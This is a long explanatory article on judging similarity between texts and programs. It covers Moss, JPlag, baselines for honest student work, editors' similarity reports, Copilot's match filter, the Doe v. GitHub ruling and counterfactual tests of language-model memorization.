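Moss (Measure Of Software Similarity) is a free service that compares the programs in a class with one another. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes its method. Suppose one student's FizzBuzz contains `if (i % 3 == 0)` and another's contains `word = n % 3 == 0 ?`, which begins a one-line choice between "Fizz" and nothing. Moss removes the spaces and replaces every name the students made up with `V`, leaving `if(V%3==0)` and `V=V%3==0?`.

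Next it cuts each string into overlapping pieces of k characters, called k-grams, and turns each piece into a number, called a hash. Identical pieces always get the same hash. The table uses k = 4 and made-up hashes.

| First student | Hash | Second student | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if(V` | 62 | `V=V%` | 54 |
| `f(V%` | **35** | `=V%3` | **23** |
| `(V%3` | 81 | `V%3=` | 48 |
| `V%3=` | 48 | `%3==` | **17** |
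| `%3==` | **17** | `3==0` | 70 |
| `3==0` | 70 | `==0?` | 91 |
| `==0)` | 29 | | |

Storing every hash would take more space than the programs themselves, so Moss keeps only some of them as fingerprints. It slides a window along the list of hashes and keeps the smallest in each window. With a window of three hashes, the first student's windows are (62, 35, 81), (35, 81, 48), (81, 48, 17), (48, 17, 70) and (17, 70, 29). The smallest hashes are 35, 35, 17, 17 and 17, so the fingerprints are 35 and 17. The second student's fingerprints are 23 and 17. Both programs share the fingerprint 17, so Moss reports a match.

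If the window holds w hashes, this method is certain to find any shared run of at least w + k − 1 characters, or 6 in the example. A run that long contains w consecutive k-grams, enough to fill a window in both programs, and identical windows have the same smallest hash. The students share exactly six characters, `V%3==0`, so the method will find them. It ignores runs shorter than k and may miss runs between k and w + k − 2 characters long. In a test on web pages, Schleimer and colleagues used k = 50 and w = 100. They kept only 2% of the hashes and were still certain to find any shared run of at least 149 characters.

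The match in the example is genuine, but it isn't evidence of copying, because almost any FizzBuzz program tests whether a number is divisible by three. Moss deals with this by making k longer than common idioms. In informal trials, Schleimer and colleagues found a sharp boundary between a value of k at which matches were probably copies and a slightly smaller one at which many were obviously innocent. They also write that nobody had ever reported a false positive, meaning a hash collision, where two different k-grams get the same number. That definition excludes matches between students who independently wrote the same code. A larger k doesn't prevent those matches if the task is so small that the whole correct program is an idiom.

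JPlag, another widely used tool, compares tokens instead of characters. Its algorithm, greedy string tiling, takes the longest run of tokens that two programs share, sets it aside, and repeats until the remaining runs are too short to count. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) notes that simple formatting changes affect this comparison less, but that the comparison mainly captures surface similarity.

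Moss and JPlag both ignore the names that programmers choose, so a student can't hide copying by renaming variables. But this also makes independent programs look more alike, since much of the evidence in a short match comes from the names, as Gabel and Su's figures showed. Ignoring names can also hide evidence of copying. Simon, Karnalim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Choosing Code Segments to Exclude from Code Similarity Detection* that if two students had both called a variable `mickey_mouse`, neither tool would detect it.

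### Leaving out what everybody wrote

Moss has two ways to discount innocent matches. The teacher can supply a base file containing the code she gave the class, and Moss ignores any match with it. She can also set a limit, N, so that Moss ignores any passage that appears in more than N programs. According to the instructions in an early version of Moss's submission script, N defaults to 10, and a passage found in many programs is probably legitimate sharing.

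Both corrections are rough independent baselines. Every student received the template, so the chance of an innocent match on it is close to 1 and the likelihood ratio is about 1. If 60 of 200 students wrote the same passage independently, the chance is about 30% and the ratio is at most about 3. Moss doesn't calculate this ratio, but by default it counts a shared passage in full until more than ten students have it, and then ignores it.

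The limit works badly in small classes. In a class of 200, the default removes any passage that more than 5% of students wrote. In a class of 12, it removes a passage only if at least 11 students wrote it, and in a class of ten it never removes anything. The script's recommended limit for short first assignments is 3 or 4, but then five students who copied a leaked solution would disappear from the report because the software would count their copying as a convention. Plagiarised film reviews distorted the human baseline for language models in a similar way.

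The limit also doesn't protect two students who happen to choose the same less common solution. Simon and colleagues describe an assignment to count the days between two dates in January or February. Most of the more than 150 students subtracted one day from the other and added 31 if the dates were in different months. Two students instead built lists of all the days and measured their length, which made their programs stand out.

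Suppose one student in 100 would think of the lists unaided. In a class of 150, the chance that at least two would is 44%. If only one in 10,000 would, the chance is about 1 in 9,000. Two cases are too few to estimate which rate is right. Programs from earlier years would help, and so would a closer look at the two programs, since students who had the same idea independently would probably differ in the details.

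Simon and colleagues advise against relying on a frequency limit, because the right setting depends too much on the assignment. They prefer that the teacher identify common code by asking why it is common. In 29 programming courses, they found four innocent reasons: the compiler requires it, it is the intuitive way to do the task, students may legitimately copy it from an outside source, or a teacher suggested it.

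They then tested whether the tools could leave such code out. Excluding a common segment reduced the number of matching lines for 26 of 29 segments in JPlag, but for fewer than half in Moss. The results were hard to predict. In Moss, excluding 29 lines of simple arithmetic functions removed about 36% of the matching lines, while excluding 19 lines of other routine functions removed less than 1%. JPlag's better result could partly be an artefact, since nobody checked whether it also removed code that wasn't common. The University of Waterloo's *Checking For Plagiarism With moss241* warns that Moss often reports false positives when it has to recognise the template by itself. A teacher who supplies a base file should therefore check that the template is gone from the report.

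### How alike honest programs are

In *Similarity and originality in code*, Mann and Frew (2006) were among the first to study normal variation in student programs alongside plagiarism. They used text searches and measures of program structure, and explored the boundary between normal variation and plagiarism with "forced plagiarism". According to Joy, Sinclair and colleagues (2012), Mann and Frew's students regarded 60% to 90% similarity as normal. That range reflects the students' opinions rather than measured similarity, but later studies show that honest programs can be very similar.

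In *Managing Plagiarism in Programming Assignments with Blended Assessment and Randomisation*, Bradley (2016) used JPlag to compare every pair of submissions for four assignments. The first two assignments gave students little choice of solution, the third gave them some and the fourth gave them a lot.

| Assignment | Students | Average similarity of a pair | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
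| Laboratory exam about a hire shop | 140 | 41% | 11 points |
| Weather data, prepared at home and finished in an exam | 166 | 34% | 12 points |
| Weather data, with a loosely specified user interface | 22 | 15% | 6.5 points |
| Board game with a computer player | 140 | 7% | 4 points |

A pair of programs with a similarity of 30% would be one standard deviation below average in the laboratory exam and more than five above average in the board game. The exam produced the most similar programs even though its rules barred students from communicating. It ran in five sessions over a week, so some students may have heard about the questions from classmates, but the average similarity was already 35% in the first session. Bradley concludes that the freedom a task leaves affects similarity more than any other feature of the assignments, though the result is tentative because there were only four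 assignments. He also assumed that few students had copied.

Kleerekoper and Schofield (2019), in *The False-Positive Rate of Automated Plagiarism Detection for SQL Assessments*, had a cleaner baseline because they used an exam where copying was practically impossible. It was supervised, and each of the 97 students got a random selection from 80 questions. The students wrote queries in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, which are short and rigidly structured. Kleerekoper and Schofield took 753 correct answers and flagged any that matched another student's answer to the same question.

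| What counts as a match | Honest exam answers flagged | Largest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same text | 15.8% | 6.3 |
| Same text, ignoring capitals | 34.6% | 2.9 |
| Also ignoring spaces, quotation marks and brackets | 56.5% | 1.8 |
| Also ignoring optional names and the order of terms | 64.4% | 1.6 |

Even if the rule catches every copied answer, as the last column assumes, an exact match is only modest evidence of copying, and it becomes weaker evidence with each step that makes copying harder to disguise. Half of these honest students had at least two answers that exactly matched somebody else's, so a teacher who waited for a second match would still suspect half of them. The rates would probably be higher in an ordinary class, because each answer in this exam had only about eight others to match.

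When the researchers ignored capitals, spaces, quotation marks and brackets, they flagged 60% of the answers under 200 characters but only 5% of the longer ones. There were few longer answers, however, so each had fewer others to match. Codility, which runs programming tests for employers, says in *Are SQL task solutions checked for plagiarism* that it doesn't check SQL because 20% to 50% of solutions can be identical by coincidence.

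A teacher can also change the task so that a match is stronger evidence of copying. Pang and Vahid (2023), in *Variability-Inducing Requirements for Programs*, added small requirements to five short exercises in an introductory course. In one exercise, students wrote a program that counts down from a number until both digits are the same, as in 46, 45, 44. The added requirement was to print the distance between the first and last numbers. One student subtracted them and another added a counter to the loop, which lowered the similarity of the two independent programs from 10.0 to 8.8 on a ten-point scale.

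The average number of pairs per exercise scoring above 9.0 fell from 687 to 135. The share of students in at least one such pair fell from 65% to 22%, although the abstract gives 52% and 20%. The raw counts understate the change, because the class grew from 329 to 539 students and so had many more pairs. Assuming everyone submitted every exercise, the rate fell from about 13 in 1,000 pairs to about 1 in 1,000.

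A program copied from another student should still match despite the extra requirements, so the drop suggests that most of the earlier matches were coincidences. But some students in the first term may have copied old solutions from the internet, and these no longer fitted the revised exercises. The average mark fell only from 98% to 96%, but the average time per exercise rose from 18 minutes to 31.

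### Stock wording in prose

The wording of a methods section is constrained much like that of a short exercise. To apply the guidance from COPE and the Text Recycling Research Project, an editor has to know who wrote the matching text, whether the new article cites it and what the passage is for. None of this affects the similarity score. Two hundred matching words raise it by the same amount whether they describe how a chemist washed her solution or what she concluded from the experiment. This is another reason for Crossref's advice against automatic rejection.

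Contracts differ from methods sections because lawyers usually do copy the matching text. Many contracts state that the document "constitutes the entire agreement between the parties". Lawyers have good reason to keep such wording, since a court might interpret a new version differently. The likelihood ratio for copying can therefore be enormous without suggesting misconduct. A high overall score is normal for a contract, so checking where the original work came from is better done by looking at the terms written for that deal.

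Systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question, have standard wording partly because their authors follow the same checklist. Authors using PRISMA, the usual one, are expected to report how many reviewers screened each record and whether they worked independently, so sentences such as "Two reviewers independently screened titles and abstracts" are hard to avoid. A team updating an older review may even need to repeat its search terms exactly. The search results are less constrained, so if two reviews of different questions both report finding 1,284 records and exclude the same numbers for the same reasons, an editor should ask why.

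### From the percentage to the passages

In *A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, Moss's home page, its operators call it a misuse of the tool to rely solely on the scores. They say that someone must look at the code, and that the case for plagiarism should stand on its own once they have. The same applies to prose. An editor with a similarity report can work through it as follows:

1. Exclude quotations, references and template text, then check what the filters removed. A filter that drops the whole methods section will also hide one that an author took from another laboratory.
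2. Start with the longest remaining match instead of the total. Several shorter matches with the same source, in the same order, may be one copied passage in which the author changed a few words.
3. Find out how rare the matching text is by searching for it elsewhere. The report may name one source for a phrase that hundreds of unrelated authors use. Twelve words that occur in only one other article can be stronger evidence than a forty-word ethics statement.
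4. Compare the score with an independent baseline from the same genre, like the 99 methods paragraphs in the earlier example.

Suppose an editor receives two manuscripts of 3,000 words each, not counting quotations and references. The chemist's scores 30% and the other scores 8%.

| | Chemist's manuscript | Other manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 900 | 240 |
| Of these, in template statements on ethics and funding | 250 | 60 |
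| Score without the template text | 24% | 6% |
| Longest remaining match | 14 words | 180 words |
| Where the remaining matches are | Methods section | Discussion |
| Where else the longest match occurs | Dozens of articles by unrelated laboratories | One article, by other authors, which the manuscript doesn't cite |

The chemist's remaining 650 matching words are all in her 1,100-word methods section. They consist of about 80 short phrases from many sources, such as "washed three times with deionized water". The section scores 59%, which would be unremarkable against that baseline. Her introduction, results and discussion contain no matches outside the template text. Nothing in the report suggests that she copied another author's work.

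The other manuscript has a single match of 180 consecutive words, in a passage that explains an unexpected result. A discussion section gives authors much more freedom than a washing procedure does. Even if the passage involved only 50 free choices between two equally good options, an independent author would reproduce it about once in a quadrillion attempts. The two texts almost certainly share an origin, but the editor still needs to find out which came first and whether the authors had permission to use the passage. A journal that investigated only scores above 25% would have questioned the chemist and let this manuscript through.

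## Reading a code match from a memorization filter

Unlike the editor who found the copied discussion passage, a programmer who gets a matching notice from GitHub Copilot can't ask the author for the source, because a language model keeps no record of where it learned a line of code. The match itself is the main evidence, and how strong it is depends on what the filter compared.

### What Copilot's filter compares

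Copilot's filter checks each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in total, against an index of public GitHub code. The programmer or her employer chooses in advance whether Copilot discards matching suggestions or shows them with a list of the matching files and any licence it could identify. According to GitHub, matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions.

Since the filter compares the surrounding code as well as the suggestion, the programmer may have typed much of the matching text herself. Suppose she writes the first 110 characters of a routine loop and Copilot supplies the last 40. The filter can report a match even though Copilot added only a predictable ending.

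The lack of a notice proves little. The index leaves out private repositories and all code hosted outside GitHub, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months. When Copilot completes code as the programmer types, it gives references only for suggestions she accepts. It doesn't check code she wrote without it, or suggestions she has changed.

The index can also contain files newer than the model's training data. The model can't have memorized those files, so the date of a matching file is worth checking. Another programmer may even have accepted the same suggestion from Copilot and published it, in which case the supposed source is also the model's output.

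### Sorting 473 matches by hand

During Copilot's early development, nearly 300 employees used it in their daily work. Albert Ziegler, an engineer on the project, used this trial to measure how often Copilot quoted its training data. GitHub published the results in 2021, so the rates come from a much weaker model than today's, but anyone reading a match still has to tell copied code from code that merely looks alike.

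Ziegler divided the code into "words", counting every bracket and punctuation mark as one and ignoring spaces. An average line had ten words. Ziegler kept every suggestion that shared at least 60 words, in the same order, with the training code. Words the user had already typed counted towards the 60.

| Step | Suggestions left |
|---|---|
| All Python suggestions in the trial | 453,780 |
| Overlap of at least 60 words with the training code | 473 |
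| After removing near-repeats of other matches | 185 |
| After removing repetitive sequences, standard lists and ordinary ways to do a task | 41 |

The last step, which relied on judgement, removed 144 suggestions. Some were long repetitive sequences, such as the same web-page tag over and over. Others were standard lists, including the prime numbers, the Greek alphabet and stock market tickers. The hardest to classify were ordinary ways of doing a task. In one, Copilot used BeautifulSoup, a Python library for extracting data from web pages, to read a list from Wikipedia. The closest match in the training data used the same few lines to read a different article, then did something else with the results. Ziegler compares such code to an everyday remark about taking out the trash, which people make in the same words without quoting anyone.

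Some of these 144 suggestions may still have been memorized. A model can only have learned the Greek alphabet from its training data, and it may well recite it. The matches were judged not to point to anyone in particular, because everybody's list is the same. For the ordinary ways of doing a task, this judgement was an educated guess, because nobody measured how often people write the same code independently.

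Other developers helped with the labelling and marked 34 cases as uncertain. The study left these out of its count of 41 recitations. If all 34 were recitations, the total would be 75. GitHub released the matching passages so that others could sort them differently.

The remaining 41 cases, which Ziegler called recitations, had some specific overlap in the code or the comments. They made up about one in 11,000 suggestions, or one for every ten weeks that a person used Copilot with Python (95% confidence interval 7 to 13 weeks). A programmer shown every notice, including repeats, would have seen slightly more than one a week, and only about 17% of them would have been recitations.

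We can't tell from GitHub's current figure of under 1% whether Copilot recites more or less than it did when Ziegler studied it. Ziegler searched the training data for overlaps of about six lines. The current filter searches public repositories for matches that are probably closer to four lines long, and it counts a FizzBuzz solution the same way it counts a recitation.

### Why a match in many files says little about one source

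All 41 recitations appeared in at least ten files, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. In one case, Copilot started an empty file with the text of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which appeared over 700,000 times in its training data. Ziegler explains that training used each file only once, so Copilot could memorize a passage only if many files contained it.

A large number of matching files makes regurgitation more plausible, because the model had more chances to memorize the passage. But it also makes an innocent match more plausible, because many programmers may write the passage that way by convention. These effects can cancel out, in which case the number of matches doesn't help the programmer tell how the model produced the code.

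The number of matching files is even weaker evidence that the model copied any particular one. If 100 files contain the same function, and the model was equally likely to have learned it from each, any given file has a 1% chance of being the source. This calculation also assumes a single source. A model that needs many repetitions learns from the files jointly, so it may not have copied any single file.

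The matching files may still have a common author. The Free Software Foundation wrote the text in all 700,000 copies of the GPL. Another recitation closely followed coursework for a robotics class. People had uploaded several variations of that coursework, quite possibly from one instructor's template. As with the duplicated JavaScript libraries, the programmer needs to count independent authors rather than files.

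The position of a match in a file helps somewhat in interpreting it. Copilot reproduced memorized code mostly near the start of a file, where it had little specific code as context. GitHub later changed Copilot to require some content in a file before it makes suggestions. Deep inside a project, the surrounding names and functions are specific to it, so a long match there is more surprising. But programmers also put licence notices and import statements (lines that load libraries) at the start of a file, and these are highly conventional.

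### Where researchers draw the line

A common definition of memorization doesn't distinguish copying code from arriving at the same code independently. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) defines a string as memorized if some prompt makes the model produce it and it occurs in the training data. By this definition, any model trained on public code has memorized FizzBuzz.

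Yang and colleagues counted only exact copies of at least six lines, including comments and spacing, as matches. A line such as `a = 1` is too short to qualify. Earlier research on English text had used fuzzy matching, which accepts a passage if enough of its three-word sequences also occur in the training data. Yang and colleagues rejected this for code because programming languages have fixed constructs that often appear in the same order, and a fuzzy search would count these as memorization.

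They then had CodeParrot, an open model trained on Python files, produce 20,000 outputs with no prompt. About 57% of the outputs contained a qualifying match, with 40,125 different matching passages in all. The rate is hundreds of times higher than Ziegler's 0.1%, largely because CodeParrot had no surrounding code to work from and each output could be 512 tokens long, which made recitation more likely.

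The strict rule reduces coincidental matches but still catches conventional code. In a sample of 381 matching passages, 216 contained licence or copyright text and 129 contained import statements. Six lines that load popular libraries in the usual order can match exactly even though they aren't original to anyone. The rule also misses real copies. If a model reproduced a 30-line function but changed a comment every five lines, no passage would count as a match.

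Some matches are very unlikely to be coincidental. The same 20,000 outputs contained 914 email addresses and 25 secret keys that also occurred in the training data. A key is a long random string, so no program would produce the same one independently. One matching key is better evidence of regurgitation than a hundred matching lines of imports, much as the four fictitious listings in Feist's directory were better evidence of copying than the real ones.

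Yang and colleagues' check of two larger models, InCoder and StarCoder, is less convincing. They ranked the models' outputs by a measure based on perplexity and searched GitHub for code from the top 100. They found matches for 81% of those from InCoder and 75% of those from StarCoder, and called this evidence of potential memorization. But a search that large will also find coincidental matches.

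In *ReproBAIT*, a more recent evaluation, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) explicitly tried to discount conventional code. They gave AI coding agents 12 hours to rebuild published biology tools without internet access. Two of the tools have public code, which the models may have seen in training, so the researchers looked for signs of memorization in two ways.

First, another language model read the record of each attempt and judged whether the agent had recalled details that weren't in the materials it received. Evidence counted as clear if the agent had accurately reproduced several non-obvious details. The researchers instructed the judge to ignore standard implementation choices, the tool's name and anything in the supplied paper or data. Second, they measured the share of the agent's code that fell inside exact matches with the original at least 25 tokens long.

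| Tool | Public code? | Attempts with clear or suggestive signs of recall | Average share of matching code, by agent and condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | Yes | 17 of 24 | 0.0–6.3% |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | Yes | 4 of 24 | 0.0–0.3% |
| A closed-source tool for designing molecules | No | 3 of 24 | Not measured |

The last row is a rough check on the judge. The agents could hardly have memorized code that was never public, yet the judge found suggestive signs of memorization in three attempts. In all three, the agent had the full paper, so the judge may have mistaken details from the paper for memories. Or the model may have remembered discussions of the tool from its training data.

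The highest overlap, 6.3%, came from Claude Opus 5 when it had only the abstract of the ProteinMPNN paper. This is at least 20 times the overlap for RFdiffusion3, which suggests that some of the matching code came from memory. However, the agents never fully rebuilt RFdiffusion3, so their code was less likely to resemble the original. For ProteinMPNN, they also received the training data in its original format, and code that reads a fixed format tends to look alike. Muthupandiyan and colleagues call the evidence of memorization moderate for ProteinMPNN and slight for the other two tools. The study had no independent baseline, so it can't show how much of the 6.3% comes from convergence.

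The two tests can also give conflicting results. The judge found signs of recall in five of Qwen3.8's six attempts at ProteinMPNN, but at most 0.2% of that model's code matched the original. A model can reproduce a remembered design in different code, which an exact-match filter like Copilot's isn't built to detect.

### Block the match or show it

A company that uses Copilot has to choose between two kinds of error. If it blocks matches, it loses correct standard code. If it allows them, it may ship a copy of licensed code without meeting the licence's terms. Suppose $p$ is the probability that a matching suggestion is a copy that would break a licence, $L$ is the cost of missing one, and $c$ is the cost of losing a harmless suggestion. Blocking is worthwhile when

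$$pL > (1-p)c.$$

If one match in 100 is a problem and blocking a harmless one wastes two minutes, blocking every match saves time overall when a missed copy would take more than 198 minutes to resolve. A licence dispute takes far longer, so on these assumptions the company should block matches.

However, the calculation overstates the case for blocking because it assumes that a harmless suggestion is always easy to replace. FizzBuzz is easy to replace, but a programmer who types it herself ends up with the same code, so blocking it gave the company no protection. The standard version of a routine that checks passwords or encrypts files is usually standard because many people have tested it. If Copilot offers an unusual version instead, a mistake in it could do more harm than a missed licence.

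Showing the match keeps the code and lets the programmer see the licence, but someone has to review it. At five minutes per match, reviewing 100 matches would take over eight hours, compared with a little over three hours lost to blocking. Reviewers can dismiss FizzBuzz at a glance and spend their time on long matches with unusual names or comments. But review is easy to skip. When Copilot's cloud agent works on a task by itself, GitHub puts the references in the session log, which a busy programmer may never open. A team that won't read the references has a good reason to block matches, at least in software it distributes to others.

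### Code that copyright doesn't protect

US copyright law has two doctrines for work that leaves its author little freedom. Under the merger doctrine, if an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways, copyright doesn't protect the expression, because that would give the author control of the idea. A loop that sums an array is an obvious candidate. The scènes à faire doctrine, from a French term for scenes that a story has to include, covers stock elements, such as the double agent in a spy novel. In software, it covers features that a program needs to run on its hardware, work with other programs or follow ordinary programming practice.

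In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a federal appeals court turned these ideas into a method for comparing programs. A court first removes the elements that efficiency or outside requirements dictate and anything in the public domain, then compares what is left. Ziegler similarly set aside 144 matches and concentrated on 41. But the doctrines don't determine whether anyone copied, since a programmer who copies unprotected material, as Feist did, doesn't infringe.

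Short, simple code isn't always safe from copyright claims, as *Oracle v. Google* showed. Part of that case concerned `rangeCheck`, a nine-line Java function that checks that a range's start doesn't come after its end and that the range fits inside an array. The trial judge, William Alsup, said in court that he had written code like it many times.

A competent programmer working independently would very probably include the same three tests, but might choose different names, a different order or another error message. The history of the code was stronger evidence than the match. Joshua Bloch had written the function at Sun Microsystems, which Oracle later bought. He then moved to Google, where he contributed code to Android that contained the same function, and he acknowledged in court that he had probably copied it. In 2012 a jury found that the nine lines infringed Oracle's copyright, and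 an appeals court upheld the finding in 2014. The parties agreed to zero damages. Google's later victory in the Supreme Court concerned a different part of Java and did not affect this finding.

If Copilot produced `rangeCheck` today, the filter would presumably find it in many repositories. The notice wouldn't include anything like Bloch's testimony, and without that, nine lines of routine checks would be much weaker evidence of copying.

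### What the court decided in Doe v. GitHub

On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, ruled in a lawsuit that anonymous programmers had brought against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. The programmers alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their open-source code without the author's name, copyright notice and licence terms that came with it. Lawyers call these copyright management information, or CMI.

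The programmers relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids intentionally removing or altering copyright management information (CMI). They did not claim that the output infringed their copyright, as the digital-rights group EFF (2025) noted. The question on appeal was whether section 1202(b) has an "identicality" requirement, according to *Doe 1 v. Github*, a case-tracking page from ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Courts that had adopted this requirement applied the section only when the defendant's copy was identical to the original.

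Judge Eric Miller's opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026) upheld the dismissal of the claim because of what "remove or alter" means. The programmers had alleged that Copilot produced "essentially verbatim" copies of their code. But the court held that, by their own account, Copilot creates new works that never contained the copyright management information (CMI), rather than removing it from an existing copy. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) quotes the resulting test, which requires plaintiffs to allege that defendants "removed or altered CMI from copies of existing protected works". A similar work that lacks the CMI isn't enough, unless other facts show that someone removed it.

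The court did not rule on whether training on public code is fair use, or on whether any of Copilot's output infringed copyright. It declined to consider a separate "input" theory, about the code that went into the models, because the programmers had forfeited it. The decision also didn't cover their two claims for breach of contract. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies that filed a brief on GitHub's side, overstated the ruling's scope in a headline saying it "saves AI Training".

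The Ninth Circuit also did not say how similar two pieces of code must be before one counts as a copy of the other. CCIA acknowledges that similarity can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed CMI, and that AI-generated code can still lead to copyright liability. A company that ships a distinctive function from a GPL project without its licence could therefore face an infringement claim. If the company ships FizzBuzz instead, its best defences are that the match doesn't show copying and that copyright doesn't protect the only sensible ways to write the program. The court did not need to consider either defence.

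## Testing whether a model memorized a text or arrived at it independently

Copilot's filter reports a matching FizzBuzz program the same way whether the model recalled a public file or worked out the answer. The direct way to tell which happened is to train a second model without that file and check whether it still writes the same program.

### Three definitions of memorization

Researchers use "memorized" in at least three senses. A training text is extractable if some prompt makes the model produce it. It is discoverable if the model continues it correctly when given its opening. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes the standard test for this, which gives the model the text's prefix and checks whether the output exactly matches the rest, called the suffix. The test uses greedy decoding, meaning the model chooses its most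 likely token at every step. Finally, a text is counterfactually memorized if a model trained on it reproduces it, but a reference model trained on the same data without that text does not.

FizzBuzz is extractable because any competent model will write it on request, and discoverable because the model can complete a typical solution from its first two lines. Neither result shows that the model needed to train on any particular file. The table below lists texts that a model might reproduce and what a reference model would probably do with each.

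| What the reference model's training data leaves out | What the reference model writes | Counterfactually memorized? |
|---|---|---|
| One public FizzBuzz file | The same program | No |
| Every FizzBuzz file | The same program, if the prompt describes the task | No |
| One of 700,000 copies of the GNU General Public License | The licence | No |
| Every copy of the licence | Something else | Yes |
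| The only file containing a certain secret key | A different key | Yes |

Only the counterfactual definition separates FizzBuzz, which a model can produce through competence, from the secret key, which it can only recall. The result depends on what the researcher leaves out of the training data. Leaving out one copy of the licence shows only that the model didn't depend on that copy. To test whether the model learned the wording from its training data, the researcher has to leave out every copy.

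### Five thousand Python functions

Retraining a large model for every disputed text would cost far too much. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) uses a cheaper approximation, comparing versions of a model from before and after it trained on certain code. This is possible because some developers publish intermediate versions of their models. The main example is OLMo-3-32B, an open model that went through general training and then a second stage on selected data. The version from before the second stage was the reference model, and the version from after it was the target, or model under test.

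One set of Python functions came from CraneCode, filtered and rewritten code that the developers used in the second stage. Meeus and colleagues kept functions of 10 to 50 lines and had a language model pick out those with meaningful logic, such as hard-coded business rules, until they had 5,000. Each model received a function's signature, which gives its name and inputs, and some of the code before it, then wrote the rest. A completion counted as near-verbatim if it scored at least 0.75 on BLEU, which measures how many short runs of tokens two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1.

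OLMo-3-32B gave near-verbatim completions for 1.6% of the functions and the reference model for 1.2%. Yet 0.5% of the functions were counterfactually memorized, not 0.4%, because the test compares the two models function by function. Converting the rounded percentages into approximate counts shows how this works:

| | Reference model succeeds | Reference model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target succeeds | 55 | 25 | 80 |
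| Target fails | 5 | 4,915 | 4,920 |
| Total | 60 | 4,940 | 5,000 |

The 25 functions that only the target completed make up the 0.5%. The difference between the two models' totals is 20, because the reference model completed five functions that the target did not. Those five also show that the models sometimes differ for reasons other than memorization, so a few of the 25 may be due to chance.

Someone who looked only at the target's output would have counted 80 memorized functions, but the reference model wrote about 55 of them too. This doesn't show that the reference model arrived at those 55 independently, because CraneCode may overlap with code from the first stage of training. The reference model may have memorized near-identical versions, or it may have filled in predictable boilerplate, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

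Across all programming languages in the study, the models counterfactually memorized 0.3% to 1.0% of functions near-verbatim. The reference models' success rate varied more, reaching 4.3% for Rust code. A raw match rate therefore depends heavily on how simple or familiar the code is.

### Code that behaves the same but looks different

A model can also reproduce a function's logic in different code. To test for this, Meeus and colleagues had an AI coding agent write ten sets of inputs for each function, run the original and the model's completion on them, and compare everything the two programs returned, printed or changed. They counted the programs as functionally equivalent if the results agreed on at least 80% of the inputs. The test was conclusive for about 90% of the functions.

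One function in the training data contained fixed values for specific cities. Given only its signature, OLMo-3-32B wrote a completely restructured version that matched the original's behavior on 80% of the inputs, while the reference model's version matched on none. A text comparison would have missed the match, because the BLEU score was only 0.26. Programming skill can't explain it, because the values were arbitrary.

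Depending on the dataset, OLMo-3-32B had memorized 1.0% to 3.4% of functions in this functional sense without reproducing them near-verbatim. The reference model also produced functionally equivalent code for up to 6.3% of functions (in C). So matches in behaviour, like matches in text, need to be compared against a reference model.

Textual similarity and the execution test mostly flagged different functions. Textual similarity missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged, and 66.9% of those it did flag were not functionally equivalent to the original. Two functions can share comments and boilerplate but differ in one condition that changes every result. If both percentages describe the same overlap, the execution test flagged about four functions for every one that textual similarity flagged. Checking the text is appropriate for protecting the exact wording of code, but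 protecting a secret pricing rule requires checking behaviour as well.

Running each function took two to five minutes on average, so the researchers also tried asking a language model whether two functions were equivalent. At a 1% false positive rate, the best model judge caught 68% of the equivalent functions in the CraneCode set, compared with at most 29% for text measures. Because only about 2% of the completions were equivalent, about 58% of the judge's flags would be correct, versus 37% for the best text measure. Even a correct flag shows only that two functions behave the same way, so the reference model is still necessary.

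Python functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced only in behaviour had an average of 83 near-duplicates in meaning in its training data, compared with 14 for functions it didn't reproduce. Meeus and colleagues suggest removing such duplicates to reduce leakage. But if 83 other functions express much the same logic, the model may have learned a common solution from all of them together rather than memorized any one of them. The test would still show that the model learned this logic in the second stage of training, but not that it learned it from the disputed function.

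### When the reference model is imperfect

Unlike the reference model, the target had trained on the whole second-stage collection, which contained more than the disputed functions. This training may have made it better at programming than the reference model, so it may have completed some functions through skill. The study would then overstate memorization. Meeus and colleagues tried to limit this by leaving task descriptions out of the prompt and choosing functions with meaningful logic. These precautions work well for arbitrary city values but less well for a function whose name reveals what it does.

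The test can also miss memorization. Another of the datasets, Stack-Edu, appeared in both stages of training. If the reference model had already memorized a function from it, the test would count the target model's match as code any model would write. For Stack-Edu, the study therefore measures only the additional memorization from seeing the code again.

Researchers could estimate the effect of skill by giving the target and reference models similar functions that neither has seen. Suppose the target succeeds where the reference fails on 3% of the functions the target trained on and 1% of the unseen ones. About one percentage point of the 3% would then reflect the target's better programming, and the other two would reflect its exposure to the functions in training. This correction matters even more when the reference is an older, weaker model, because it will fail at many functions that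 a newer model could write without having seen them.

### Texts that survive deletion

A reference model can also learn a text that its developers have deleted from its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* describes a test of this. Researchers trained models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. For each document, they gave the model the first 25 tokens and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) completed 151,598 passages. The researchers then removed these passages from the data, trained a new model and repeated the test.

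When the researchers removed only exact copies of the 50-token passages, the new models still completed as many as 40% of them. The researchers looked up a random sample of these completed passages in the original data and found near-duplicates of every one. A famous quotation with different punctuation, for example, is not an exact copy, but a model learns the same words from it. When the researchers removed any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models completed only about 1% of the passages. These were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

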